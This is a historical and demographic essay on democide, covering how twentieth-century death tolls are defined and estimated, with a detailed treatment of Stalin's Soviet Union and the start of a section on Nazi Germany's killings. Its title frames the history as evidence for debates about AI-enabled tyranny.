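# Democide: the death toll of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes and what it implies about AI-enabled tyranny

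## What counts as killing by a government, and how the dead are counted

Democide is the killing of unarmed people by governments. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel proposed the word in *Death By Government* (1994) because he wanted a term for killing by states equivalent to "murder" by private persons. Four twentieth-century regimes dominate the subject: the Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany, China under Mao, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979.

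Historians and demographers still disagree by millions about how many people these regimes killed, and for China by tens of millions. The estimates change a good deal with the definition of a killing and the method of counting. They also bear on a newer debate in AI governance about whether a dictatorship that used AI to make itself last would cause mass casualties on the scale of an AI-assisted attack, or would be a grim but largely bloodless alternative to one. Past tyrannies supply much of the evidence for that debate.

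### Democide, genocide and politicide

Rummel defines democide as the "intentional government killing of an unarmed person or people". He counts a killing as intentional when officials set out to kill, as when they shoot prisoners, massacre a village or fill an execution quota. He also includes foreseeable deaths that officials cause through reckless disregard for life. He calls this "practical intentionality" and compares it to a mother letting her baby die of malnutrition. It covers deaths from forced labour, in lethal camps and during deportations, as well as deaths in famines and epidemics when the authorities withhold aid or knowingly make matters worse. Rummel counts the deaths of Soviet prisoners on the way to the labour camps as democide, even though he accepts that the government wanted them alive as workers.

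He also defines government broadly, as whoever actually rules, including a communist party that stands above the formal state or a rebel or warlord army in a region it has conquered. Killings by death squads and other private groups count if officials approve of them or ignore them.

Rummel excludes soldiers who die in battle, armed people who die in a riot, and convicts executed for crimes that most countries treat as capital, unless the state invented the charge. He also excludes civilians killed in an attack on a military target, such as a munitions plant, as war deaths, but he counts deaths from the indiscriminate bombing of a city as democide. He therefore includes the American fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, along with the largely British food blockade of Germany and its allies in the First World War. Under this definition, some democracies have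 committed democide.

Genocide is the older term and the one with legal force. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) applies it to five kinds of act committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. These are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and transferring its children to another group. A state can therefore commit genocide without killing anyone, while the definition excludes the killing of people targeted as landlords, "wreckers" or suspected opponents, however many die.

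According to the political scientist Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, the first draft of the Convention protected political groups, but the final text dropped them after the Soviet Union and its allies objected. Harff and Rummel independently came up with the word politicide for the killing of people because of their political or social affiliation. For both genocide and politicide, Harff requires a sustained policy aimed at destroying a group. She sets no minimum number of deaths, and she classes the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Khomeini as genocide. Democide does not require that a group be targeted, so a single murder by the police can qualify.

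The choice of term determines which deaths a data set includes. In Cambodia most of the victims were Khmer, like their killers, so some scholars denied that the killing was genocide, while others coined the term "auto-genocide" for it. Harff, in a later assessment of Rummel's work, notes that the term "democide" avoids this problem entirely. For China, Harff's list of episodes since 1955 includes the repression of 1959 and the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against supposed enemies inside the party and society, but not the famine of 1959–61, which Rummel eventually counted. Anyone who compares the two scholars' figures for Mao without knowing this will mistake a difference in definition for a disagreement about evidence.

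The famine clause is the most contestable part of Rummel's definition. Harff observes that Rummel infers intent from outcomes, so nearly any government action that leads inevitably to death counts. This approach has a good reason behind it, since rulers seldom write down that they mean people to starve. But it makes the death toll depend on a judgement about what rulers knew and when, as well as on a count of bodies. Rummel later raised his world total from 169 million to 262 million after deciding that the Chinese famine was intentional and adopting a higher figure for colonial killing.

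An authoritarian regime monopolises political power but largely leaves churches, firms and families alone if they keep out of politics. A totalitarian regime also imposes an ideology, mobilises the population behind it and leaves almost no part of private life free of the state. The four regimes named above were all totalitarian, at least during the years of their worst killing. The difference is one of degree, and governments can move from one category to the other over time. The distinction matters for death tolls because a state that takes the harvest, assigns work and forbids people to move can kill them through hunger alone, which a military junta that only bans opposition parties is poorly placed to do.

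### Four kinds of death

Executions and massacres are the clearest kind of state killing because nobody seriously doubts that they are intentional. They include shootings after sham trials, killings to meet a quota, and gassing in extermination camps.

Deaths in custody come from hunger, disease, cold or overwork in camps, prisons, transports and places of exile. The state controls the food, shelter and work, so it is almost fully responsible for these deaths, though it may have aimed to extract labour or punish people rather than kill them.

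In a policy famine, government decisions cause the hunger or greatly worsen it, typically because officials take too much grain and then stop people from leaving to find food. Intent is hardest to establish in these famines. Some leaders used hunger as a weapon, some refused to believe the reports, and some did one and then the other. Drought or flood may also have contributed.

Wartime deaths of civilians and prisoners pose a different problem, because the same people are often also counted in the war's death toll. A prisoner of war who starves in a camp is in custody in the ordinary sense, but he belongs with the wartime dead because he was captured in the war.

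The proportions vary so much between regimes that a single total leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. Famine caused most of the deaths under Mao, while the Nazis killed mainly by gas, shooting and the deliberate starvation of captives. Two historians who agree on all the archival evidence can still publish figures many millions apart if one counts only executions as killing and the other counts all four kinds.

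Some deaths can also be counted twice. Demographers' estimates of famine deaths usually include every death above the normal level, whatever the cause. If the police shot 50,000 people in a province during a famine and the registrar recorded their deaths, the famine estimate already includes them, and adding the police's own tally would count them again.

### Where the numbers come from

Perpetrators' own records are the best source for killing that a bureaucracy organised. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), in *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, notes that no single German document accounts for every death in the Holocaust, though hundreds of thousands of pages together do. These are fullest on the transports to the killing centres and the gassings there, and thinner on open-air shootings. A reference article from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, describes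 the figures for deportations from western Europe as very reliable and those in the mobile shooting squads' reports as less exact. It adds that Adolf Eichmann's office, which organised the deportations, probably held overall statistics that were destroyed or disappeared.

Officials also disguise deaths in their own records. During the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, inspectors from the central statistical office in Moscow went through the death records and changed "from starvation" to "cause of death unknown" or "from exhaustion". Vallin, Mesle and colleagues report this in *The Great Famine* but still trust much of the material. They think the Soviet leadership falsified the census results it published but left the detailed returns in the secret archives unaltered. That is plausible, since planners needed to know how many people they had. The survival of unaltered returns is also why opening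 an archive can change an estimate of the dead by millions.

Censuses and death registers cover people whose killing nobody recorded, but they do not distinguish shootings from deaths by typhus. They also fail when they are most needed, because registrars flee, fall ill or lose track, and their superiors may prefer a low number. Vallin and colleagues estimate that about 530,000 Ukrainian deaths went unregistered because of the crisis and official concealment, most of them in 1933. Demographers can test such data for consistency, because a population must change by its births minus its deaths plus net migration. *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* shows that Chinese figures fail this test. Between 1960 and 1964 the population grew more slowly than the registered births and deaths imply, which could be right only if more people left the country than entered it. The same review describes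 the long-run trends as secure and the short-term swings as still uncertain, which leaves famine deaths uncertain too.

Mass graves are strong evidence of how people died. Bound wrists or a bullet hole in a skull will establish an execution even if official records contradict it. Graves are much weaker evidence of how many people died, because investigators can open only some of the pits and must extrapolate to the rest, and victims of hunger or disease may lie in the same ground. The Nazis also dug up mass graves late in the war and burned the corpses, leaving fewer bodies to count. In Cambodia, *GIS for empirical research design* uses the coordinates of execution sites to study how the violence later affected parents' spending on schooling, but the coordinates don't establish how many people died at each site.

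Where a state kept no usable records, researchers can estimate the death toll by surveying survivors. Interviewers visit a random sample of households, ask who lived there at the start of the period and who has died since, and scale the results up to the whole population. *Users' guides to the medical literature* (Mills, Checchi and colleagues, 2008) describes the weaknesses of this method. The most troublesome is survival bias. A household in which everyone died has nobody left to interview, so surveys undercount most where killing was most thorough. Respondents and interviewers may also misreport deaths. In a 2001 survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one interviewer had close ties to the rebel forces and under-reported deaths. Surveys can also overcount. A study of Iraqi children under sanctions reported 500,000 excess deaths, but when the investigators returned a year later and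 traced many of the same participants, they could identify only 15% of that excess. Surveys about historical regimes also depend on memories of distant events, and those that rely on refugees may be skewed because people who escaped may have suffered more or less than those who stayed.

### Excess deaths

Researchers usually measure the death toll of a famine, or of any crisis in which hunger and disease cause most of the deaths, by estimating excess deaths. These are the deaths above the number that the normal death rate would have produced.

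Excess deaths = Σ (observed death rate − baseline death rate) × population

The calculation adds up excess deaths over the years of the crisis. Mills and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of 19,500 households in Congo, which found 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people per month. They used the average for the rest of sub-Saharan Africa, 1.5, as the baseline. Over the sixteen months of the study, the difference comes to 607,000 deaths across the country. Had the baseline been Congo's own peacetime rate, and had that rate been 1.8, the estimate would have been half as large.

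An invented country makes the sensitivity easier to see. Its population stays at 100 million, to keep the sums simple, and its normal death rate is 20 per 1,000 a year. During a three-year crisis, officials register death rates of 26, 44 and 26 per 1,000. The yearly excesses are 6, 24 and 6 per 1,000, which add up to 36 per 1,000, or 3.6 million excess deaths.

A second researcher sees in the same registers that mortality had been falling before the crisis, thanks to vaccination and cleaner water. The decline would plausibly have continued without the crisis, so the researcher extends it through the baseline, a step that *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality in settings affected by crises* supports. If the normal rate would have averaged 16 over the three years, the excess is 4.8 million deaths.

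The registers may also be incomplete. If officials recorded only 80% of deaths during the crisis, the true rates were 32.5, 55 and 32.5, and the excess over the original baseline of 20 rises to 6 million. Both corrections together give 7.2 million, double the starting figure.

| Baseline death rate | Share of crisis deaths registered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 1,000 | 100% | 3.6 million |
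| 16 per 1,000 | 100% | 4.8 million |
| 20 per 1,000 | 80% | 6.0 million |
| 16 per 1,000 | 80% | 7.2 million |

Nobody in this example has cheated. The corrections also interact, which is easy to miss. If registrars overlooked a fifth of all deaths in ordinary years too, then the true baseline was 25 rather than 20, and the excess is 4.5 million instead of 6 million. The extra failure of registration during the crisis raises the estimated toll, but evidence for it is the scarcest.

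The choice of baseline also changes estimates made from real data. Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, estimated 612,600 deaths from all causes between January 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 71,100 were excess deaths when compared with death rates from a drought-free period in 2015–16, and 104,700 when compared with a similar period in 2020–21. Excess deaths are a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in the baseline changes them a lot. Somalia has had no census since 1975, so the population figure used to convert death rates into deaths is also an estimate.

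A baseline is even harder to set for a long dictatorship. Demographers can compare death registers from just before and just after a hurricane, but after a decade of upheaval it is unclear which year was normal. A baseline from the regime's own quieter years treats any killing in those years as normal. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of the historian Frank Dikötter's book on the Chinese famine, Ó Gráda (2011) disputes Dikötter's assumption that the normal death rate was 10 per 1,000. Ó Gráda puts the rate just after the revolution at about 25 and thinks it very unlikely that the communists could have cut it so far in under a decade. Such a cut, he adds, would have saved over thirty million lives in the meantime. He also notes that famines are nearly always blamed on somebody and that people read the excess deaths as a measure of guilt. This gives both accusers and defenders a motive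 to choose the baseline that suits their case.

### Missing people and dead people

Sometimes researchers have no usable death registers, only a census from before the crisis and another from after it. They project the population in the first census forward as if the crisis had not happened and compare the result with the second. The shortfall is larger than the number of deaths because it also includes children who were never conceived and people who moved away.

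Suppose the invented country normally has 40 births per 1,000 people a year, or 4 million. Over three years, with 12 million births and 6 million deaths, its population should grow from 100 million to 106 million. The second census counts 99 million, 7 million fewer than expected. Births had fallen to 3 million a year, which accounts for 3 million of the missing people, and emigration accounts for another 400,000. The remaining 3.6 million are excess deaths, so reporting all 7 million as dead would nearly double the toll.

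An error in the assumed birth rate can distort both the population shortfall and the estimate of excess deaths. If the researcher sets the normal rate at 45 instead of 40, the expected population rises to 107.5 million and the shortfall to 8.5 million. With good birth registers, this doesn't affect the death toll, because the additional 1.5 million can be identified as lost births. Without them, the researcher must also guess how many children were born during the crisis. If the normal rate is kept at 40 but the researcher guesses 3.6 million births a year when there were 3 million, the estimate of excess deaths rises from 3.6 million to 5.4 million, because it includes 1.8 million infants who were never born. Vallin and colleagues make a related criticism of Robert Conquest, an early historian of the Ukrainian famine. He projected the population growth of the 1920s into the 1930s, although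 couples in the 1920s were still having children they had postponed because of war.

Some of the births missing during a famine are only delayed by a few years, as Ó Gráda notes of China, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on the date of the later census.

For Ukraine, Vallin and colleagues divide a shortfall of 4.6 million into 2.6 million excess deaths, 1.1 million lost births and 0.9 million people deported. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute (HURI), in *Demographic Research*, reports that demographers at Ukraine's Ptoukha Institute instead estimate 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million lost births. The combined losses are almost the same, but the second estimate of excess deaths is 50% higher. Part of the difficulty is that Vallin and colleagues treat the deported as migrants, so their 2.6 million excludes those who died in camps outside Ukraine, who have to be looked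 for among the deaths in custody.

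## The Soviet Union under Stalin

Joseph Stalin controlled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in March 1953. In late 1929 his government began forced collectivisation, merging peasant farms into large collectives, and over the next two years it deported about 1.8 million people from families it labelled kulaks, or rich peasants. A famine followed. In 1937–38 the security police, the NKVD, shot about 680,000 people in the campaign later known as the Great Terror. During the Second World War the NKVD deported whole nationalities, and famine returned in 1946–47.

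Hunger killed more people under Stalin than execution, the camps and exile combined. Any estimate of his regime's death toll therefore depends mainly on estimates of famine deaths and on whether those deaths are judged to be killings.

### The mass operations of 1937–38

Most victims of the Great Terror were former kulaks, priests, petty criminals and members of suspect nationalities, rather than party leaders convicted at show trials. The police killed many of them to fill quotas. NKVD Order No. 00447, which the party leadership approved at the end of July 1937, set how many people each region was to shoot and how many it was to send to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The first limits for the whole country were about 76,000 people to be shot and 193,000 to be imprisoned. In each region a three-man board called a troika, usually the NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor,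 passed sentence from case summaries. The accused were not present and could not appeal.

The order allowed regional chiefs to ask Moscow for higher quotas, and many did so repeatedly. A chief who stopped at his quota risked looking soft on enemies, a fault for which the NKVD was arresting its own officers. Interrogators also forced prisoners to name accomplices, which led to more arrests. By the time Stalin halted the operation in November 1938, the boards had condemned about five times as many people to death as the order first allowed. Separate operations against nationalities with ties to hostile states had no quotas. The largest, against Poles, killed more than 111,000 people.

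Some regions exceeded even the raised limits. According to *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police* (Wheatcroft, 1999), Soviet prosecutors found in 1939 that the NKVD in Turkmenistan had shot at least 812 (25%) more people than the 3,225 Moscow had authorised. National statistics are too low if they add up the authorised limits instead of the actual shootings. But Turkmenistan was remote and its police were unusually aggressive, so other regions may not have exceeded their limits by as much.

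*Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) gives the recorded number of people shot in 1937–38 as 681,692, compared with 1,118 in 1936. The 1937–38 figure comes from an internal police report of 1953. In *Soviet Repression Statistics*, the economist Ellman (2002) estimated all deaths from repression in those two years, including deaths in custody, by reading the police records first literally and then as sceptically as he could.

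| Repression deaths, 1937–38 | Literal reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shot in NKVD cases | 682,000 | 850,000 |
| Died in detention | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Other executions above the usual level | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Died after release from the camps | 0 | 644,000 |
| Sum | 834,000 | 1,699,000 |
| Ellman's adjusted figure | 950,000 | 1.2 million |

Ellman raises the literal sum to 950,000, without showing a calculation, because the records omit some killings and some deaths in detention, and because some prisoners died soon after release. The sceptical sum assumes that all 644,000 prisoners released in those years had died by the end of 1938. Ellman rejects that assumption, partly because the head of the NKVD asked in April 1937 for a programme to return released prisoners to work, which suggests that many were able-bodied. If three-quarters of them survived, the sum falls to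 1,216,000. The upper end of his range therefore depends on an assumed survival rate, but shootings make up most of the total at either end.

The police totals for later years leave out whole episodes, including the shooting of almost 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940. Memorial, a Russian society that documented Soviet repression, calculated that 1.0 to 1.1 million people were shot on political charges over the whole Soviet period, as Zhemkova reports in *The scale of Soviet political terror*.

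### Camps, prisons and exile

The Gulag was the administration that ran the labour camps and colonies. According to Ellman, Soviet courts and police boards sentenced 17 to 18 million people to detention between 1930 and 1956, many of them for ordinary crimes. Gulag officials recorded 1.6 to 1.7 million deaths in the camps and colonies over those years. About a million prisoners died during the Second World War alone.

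The recorded figure is too low because camps released prisoners who were about to die. Commanders had to answer for both high mortality and poor output, and dying prisoners made both worse. A 1930 order set out how to discharge the old, the disabled and the very ill, whom a later order described as "unfit for work ballast". In 1942 the authorities approved a list of conditions that qualified prisoners for release, including two bureaucratic terms for starvation. In April 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to count the deaths of released prisoners in their mortality statistics. Ellman repeats the story of a woman whose father's Siberian camp told her in 1942 to collect him. The wartime journey took two months, and he had died by the time she arrived.

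Nobody has a reliable count of the Gulag prisoners who died after medical release. *'Factory of invalids'* (Nakonechnyi 2020), the first detailed study of medical release, concludes that camp doctors deliberately kept these deaths out of the registers. Nakonechnyi considers this the main reason recorded mortality is too low, ahead of deaths that camps reported as escapes. He and Wheatcroft have disagreed over the evidence, and *Gulag Medical Releases* (2024) is Nakonechnyi's reply.

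The practice of releasing sick prisoners changed a good deal over time, so a single correction for all years is unsafe. After a decree of June 1939 banned early release, the Gulag freed 54,000 prisoners in the first quarter of 1940, only three of them because of illness. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos argues that detention killed at least six million people. Her critics reply that the evidence is indirect and that she misreads it.

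Ellman's own estimate of prisoner deaths, perhaps one million, is lower than the Gulag's total death toll because he counts only political prisoners. He acknowledges that the estimate is rough. About a fifth of inmates had political convictions, and he assumes that they died at twice the rate of the others, then rounds up for missing records. Rummel's definition of democide does not distinguish between political and other prisoners, so a thief starved to death in a camp counts as much as a dissident.

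Deportees died in guarded settlements outside the camps, in Siberia, the north and Central Asia. After the kulaks, the regime deported the Koreans of the Far East in 1937, more than 900,000 Soviet Germans and Finns in 1941, and in 1943–44 entire peoples whom Stalin accused of helping the Germans, including 484,000 Chechens and Ingush and 182,000 Crimean Tatars. Nearly a quarter of those taken from the North Caucasus died in exile. The NKVD opened a personal file only when a deportee arrived, so people who died on the journey have none, as Zhemkova points out.

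Of the 1.8 million peasants deported in 1930–31, only 1.3 million remained in their settlements at the start of 1932. Most of the missing half million had escaped, but an unknown number had died. Officials recorded about 390,000 further deaths among exiled peasants from 1932 to 1940, and about half a million among all deportees from 1940 to 1952. Ellman estimates that deportation killed 1 to 1.5 million people, allowing for deaths in transit and before registration.

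### The famines

Collectivisation gave the state control of the harvest, which it used to feed the growing cities and pay for imported machinery. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports that the government did not lower its demands after a poor harvest in 1931. In some areas peasants ate their seed grain, which reduced the next harvest. Stalin cut the 1932 targets but told officials to collect as much as they could. From late 1932 officials in Ukraine took other food as well as grain, and the authorities closed the republic's borders to peasants looking for food.

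The Ptoukha Institute's estimate of 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million lost births in Ukraine comes from *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* by Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015). They first had to correct most of their data, then used births, deaths and migration to reconstruct Ukraine's population for each year between the 1926 and 1939 censuses. The 1926 census had missed about 6% of children under five. The 1937 census was competent, but it counted fewer civilians in Ukraine than in 1926, and the government declared it defective and executed or imprisoned its organisers.

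Officials falsified the 1939 census. *Regional variations of 1932–34 famine losses in Ukraine* (Wolowyna, Plokhy and colleagues, 2016) explains that officials reassigned the census forms of 383,600 prisoners living outside Ukraine to five Ukrainian provinces, probably to raise the count in rural areas that the famine had depopulated. Removing these and other false additions lowers Ukraine's recorded 1939 population by about 800,000.

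The demographers estimated baseline mortality by drawing a straight line between the death rates at each age in 1931 and 1935. By this measure, almost 90% of the excess deaths fell in 1933, most of them in the first half of the year. Excess deaths equalled 16.5% of the rural population and 4% of the urban population. Rudnytskyi and colleagues dismiss the widely repeated figure of 10 million deaths in Ukraine, which rests on unconfirmed testimony.

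Migration is the least certain part of any such reconstruction. Estimates of Ukraine's net migration loss between 1927 and 1938 run as high as 1.3 million people, and disagreement over this figure helps explain why Vallin and colleagues estimated only 2.6 million excess deaths.

The team later applied the method to Russia in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* (Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues, 2020) and found 3.3 million excess deaths there, or 32 per 1,000 people, compared with 133 in Ukraine. The Russian figure is less secure because registration was less complete there. Levchuk gave a total of 8.7 million for the whole Soviet Union at a press conference, according to the Kyiv Post.

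Other estimates for the country are lower. Naumenko (2017) lists 5.7 million from the economic historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, 7 million from Robert Conquest and 8.5 million from the Russian demographer Evgeny Andreev and colleagues. Davies and Wheatcroft object that the 8.5 million figure rests on too low a baseline for normal deaths, because it leaves out the deaths of infants and people in poorer republics that registrars missed even in ordinary years.

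Kazakhstan lost a larger share of its people than any other republic, 22.4% by Levchuk's estimate. Most Kazakhs were herders. The state forced them to settle and took their animals and grain, and the herds collapsed, leaving them with nothing to eat. Markevich and colleagues put the deaths at 1 to 1.5 million but exclude Kazakhstan from their statistical analysis because it has no reliable mortality data for those years. The deaths are also harder to count because about a million Kazakhs left the republic in 1931–33. Ellman cites an estimate that 400,000 of them eventually returned, 400,000 settled elsewhere in the Soviet Union and 200,000 went abroad.

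The famine of 1946–47, which followed the Second World War and a drought, killed an estimated 1 to 1.5 million people, even though the state held enough grain to feed them all.

### What the archives changed

Until the late 1980s Western scholars had no access to the police records and worked from memoirs, émigré testimony and economic clues. Conquest's *The Great Terror* (1968) set the popular view. According to Wheatcroft, Conquest arrived at 12 million camp deaths for 1936–50 by assuming an average of eight million prisoners and a death rate of 10% a year for fifteen years. The records that the Russian historian Viktor Zemskov began to publish in 1989 indicated an average death rate of about 7%, not very far from Conquest's figure. But the camps had held one to two million people, so the deaths came to about 1.6 million.

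Conquest's estimate of executions was much more accurate. He inferred from memoirs that the police shot about a tenth of those they arrested, and he believed they had arrested seven million people in 1937–38. From this and other clues, he estimated that around one million were shot. He had greatly overestimated the number of arrests and greatly underestimated the share of those arrested who were shot, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Wheatcroft, his most persistent critic, concedes that the estimate was closer to the archival figure than he had expected.

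Getty and colleagues supplied the main evidence for the low estimates. They found 2.0 million people in all camps, colonies and prisons at the start of 1939, while Conquest had estimated nine million. They documented almost 1.5 million deaths in the 1930s by execution, in custody and in peasant exile, and thought it unlikely that a full count would reach two million. Their count of camp deaths has held up well, except that it omits prisoners who were released when they were close to death.

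Rosefielde (1997), in *Documented Homicides and Excess Deaths*, attacked Getty and colleagues' work but misread it as claiming that no more than two million people had died of all causes connected with Stalin's rule, including famine. Getty and colleagues had expressly excluded starvation in the famine. Rosefielde's own minimum was 5.2 million deaths between 1930 and 1939: 1.6 million from execution, custody and exile, 2.8 million from the famine, and 0.8 million from collectivisation. Census data implied 9.7 million excess deaths, nearly all of which he regarded as probable homicides.

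Rosefielde's total was in line with that of Davies and Wheatcroft, who had estimated about 10 million excess deaths for 1926–39. If Levchuk's famine estimate is right, the true figure is higher. The weak step in Rosefielde's argument was treating excess deaths as evidence of homicide, since a census cannot show that a death was a homicide. Conquest's figure of 16 to 18 million, by contrast, fits the censuses only if one assumes implausibly many births in the early 1930s and reduces the 1939 population by more than most specialists accept.

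Conquest also suspected that the police had falsified their records. Wheatcroft answers that these were secret working papers, that camp officials who wanted food for their prisoners had no reason to report too few of them, and that the officials who briefed Khrushchev on their predecessors' crimes had more to lose than to gain by hiding any. This argument is persuasive for the number of prisoners but weaker for deaths, which commanders had a motive to underreport. Conquest had also warned that the categories in the files could mislead even where the totals were right. Medical release supports his warning, because camps released dying prisoners and so kept many of their deaths out of the camp figures.

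The records also showed that the Gulag freed 5.4 million people between 1934 and 1952, a turnover that neither side had foreseen. It held fewer prisoners at any one time than Conquest had thought, but Ellman observes that, because of this turnover, the number who passed through was of the same order as the old high estimates.

### Whether the famine was intended

Few historians now deny that government policy caused the famine of 1931–34 or made it far worse. They disagree about whether Stalin meant peasants to die, and Ukrainians in particular, and nobody has found an order to starve Ukraine. Conquest, Anne Applebaum and Andrea Graziosi argue that from late 1932 Stalin used hunger to break Ukraine, where resistance to collectivisation was strong and national feeling worried Soviet leaders. Davies and Wheatcroft argue that the government caused the famine by putting industrialisation above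 all else, and then managed it badly. They attribute Ukraine's greater suffering to its being a grain region with bad weather.

In 2002 Ellman thought the evidence on the famine was enough to find Stalin guilty of manslaughter or criminal negligence, but not murder. An agriculture official had told Stalin in July 1932 that the harvest was average and considerably better than the last. The state collected less grain in 1932–33 than in any other year of the decade, which suggests that the size of the harvest also mattered. A wish to kill Ukrainians would not explain the deaths of Russians and Kazakhs. But Ellman did not accept ignorance as a full excuse, because Stalin's repression had made it dangerous to bring him bad news. In later work he moved towards the opposing view and argued that Stalin was willing to let peasants he regarded as saboteurs starve.

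Markevich and colleagues digitised archival data on deaths, harvests and grain collection in the provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They calculate that Ukraine grew enough grain in 1932 to feed itself. Among provinces that produced similar amounts of grain, the state took more from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, and those provinces had higher mortality in 1933. The same pattern appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, the size of the harvest made no difference to mortality, which is hard to explain if weather caused the famine.

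By a rough calculation, deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. Biased grain collection accounts for about half of the effect. The main limitation is that nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so the ethnicity of the dead is inferred from the make-up of each area. The same relationship holds across smaller districts.

The geography of the deaths also counts against grain collection as the sole cause. Levchuk and colleagues found that Ukraine's worst losses were around Kyiv and Kharkiv, not in the southern steppe, which supplied most of the grain. Hostility to Ukrainians can't be the whole explanation either, because the highest death rate in Ukraine or Russia, 208 per 1,000, was in Russia's Volga German region. Wolowyna and colleagues tested several explanations for the pattern within Ukraine and concluded that none accounts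 for all of it.

This evidence indicates that government policy, rather than weather, caused the famine in Ukraine, and that the policy hit Ukrainians hardest. To call the famine genocide, one must also show that the government intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group, and statistics on grain collection cannot settle that. Democide does not require such intent. A government that takes the remaining food from starving villages and stops the inhabitants from leaving meets Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life, whatever its aim.

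In Kazakhstan, officials wanted to turn nomads into settled farmers who would deliver meat and grain. The historian Sarah Cameron, who wrote a book on the Kazakh famine, finds that they expected their campaign to cost lives but sees no evidence of a plan to eliminate the Kazakhs as a people. Recklessness is therefore easier to establish than an intent to kill.

### The total, and what ended in 1953

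In the table below, the low figures are recorded deaths or the lowest demographic estimates. The high figures are the top of the published range, including Conquest's later figure of 1.5 million executions, Alexopoulos's estimate for the camps, and the upper limit of 10.8 million famine deaths in *The Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*. The central figures are rounded judgements. For the camps, the central figure is the recorded deaths plus about 0.3 million to account for prisons, false escapes and prisoners released to die.

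| Kind of death (millions) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Camps, colonies and prisons | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Deportation and exile | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Famine of 1931–34 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Famine of 1946–47 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| All | 9.8 | 12.4 | 21.3 |

The total of the high column is much less credible than its individual entries, because every extreme estimate would have to be right at once. Some deaths in camps and exile are probably counted again in the famine figures. Without the famines, the central total is 4.2 million. The table excludes wartime deaths outside the camps and exile, as well as the Soviet prisoners of war whom Germany killed. Rummel's estimate of 61.9 million covers 1917 to 1987, but even for that longer period it is far higher than the archives support.

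On 27 March 1953, three weeks after Stalin's death, the new leaders declared an amnesty that freed 1.2 million prisoners. Political arrests had already been falling for several years. According to Zhemkova, the security police made about 74,000 arrests in 1949, 17,747 in 1952, 12,448 in 1953 and 1,495 in 1954, then a total of about 12,000 from 1959 to 1987. The mass deportations stopped, and most of the exiled peoples of the North Caucasus went home during the later 1950s, though the Crimean Tatars and Volga Germans could not. The country had no further famine. The Communist Party kept its monopoly of power and its secret police for almost four more decades, but it never again killed its citizens on the scale it had under Stalin.

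## Nazi Germany and occupied Europe

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933 and held power until he killed himself at the end of April 1945. Historians have recently estimated that his regime killed 11 to 14 million civilians and prisoners, about half of them Jews. Most of the victims were foreigners, and German forces and their allies shot, gassed or starved nearly all of them after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. Stalin, by contrast, killed mostly Soviet citizens, who starved in peacetime.

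### From shooting to gas

The regime first tried gas on disabled people. USHMM's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs* dates the first experiments to October 1939, at the start of a programme that officials called "euthanasia". The historian Christian Gerlach notes in *The Extermination of the European Jews* that some of the programme's staff later took part in killing Jews.

The mass murder of Jews by shooting began with the invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Mobile units called Einsatzgruppen followed the army. They belonged to the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the police and the camps. In *Holocaust*, an essay in Eurozine, the historian Timothy Snyder writes that the units shot Jewish men in June, began shooting women and children in July, and were destroying whole communities by August and September. With local auxiliaries and Romanian troops, the Germans killed a million Jews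 in the Soviet Union and the Baltic states by the end of 1941 and another 700,000 by the end of 1942.

Starvation was also part of the invasion plan. Under the Hunger Plan, Germany would take the food of Ukraine and southern Russia, and some 30 million people in Belarus, northern Russia and the Soviet cities would starve. The plan assumed a quick victory that never came, but the army did starve its prisoners of war and the besieged city of Leningrad.

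The deaths of Soviet prisoners of war led directly to the gassing of Jews at Auschwitz. In early September 1941 the commandant, Rudolf Höss, tested the poison Zyklon B on 600 Soviet prisoners and 250 inmates whom the staff had judged unfit for work. The SS had meant to use captured soldiers as labourers at Auschwitz-Birkenau and Majdanek, but by January 1942 only a few hundred of the 10,000 sent to Auschwitz were still alive. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, decided to fill the camps with 150,000 Jews instead.

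Auschwitz-Birkenau became one of five killing centres, along with Chełmno, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Concentration camps held prisoners, many of whom died, whereas staff at the killing centres murdered most people soon after they arrived. Two-thirds of the Jews who died in the war were dead by the end of 1942. Auschwitz is better known than the other killing centres partly because it was also a labour camp, and some of its prisoners survived to write about it. Only a few dozen people survived Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

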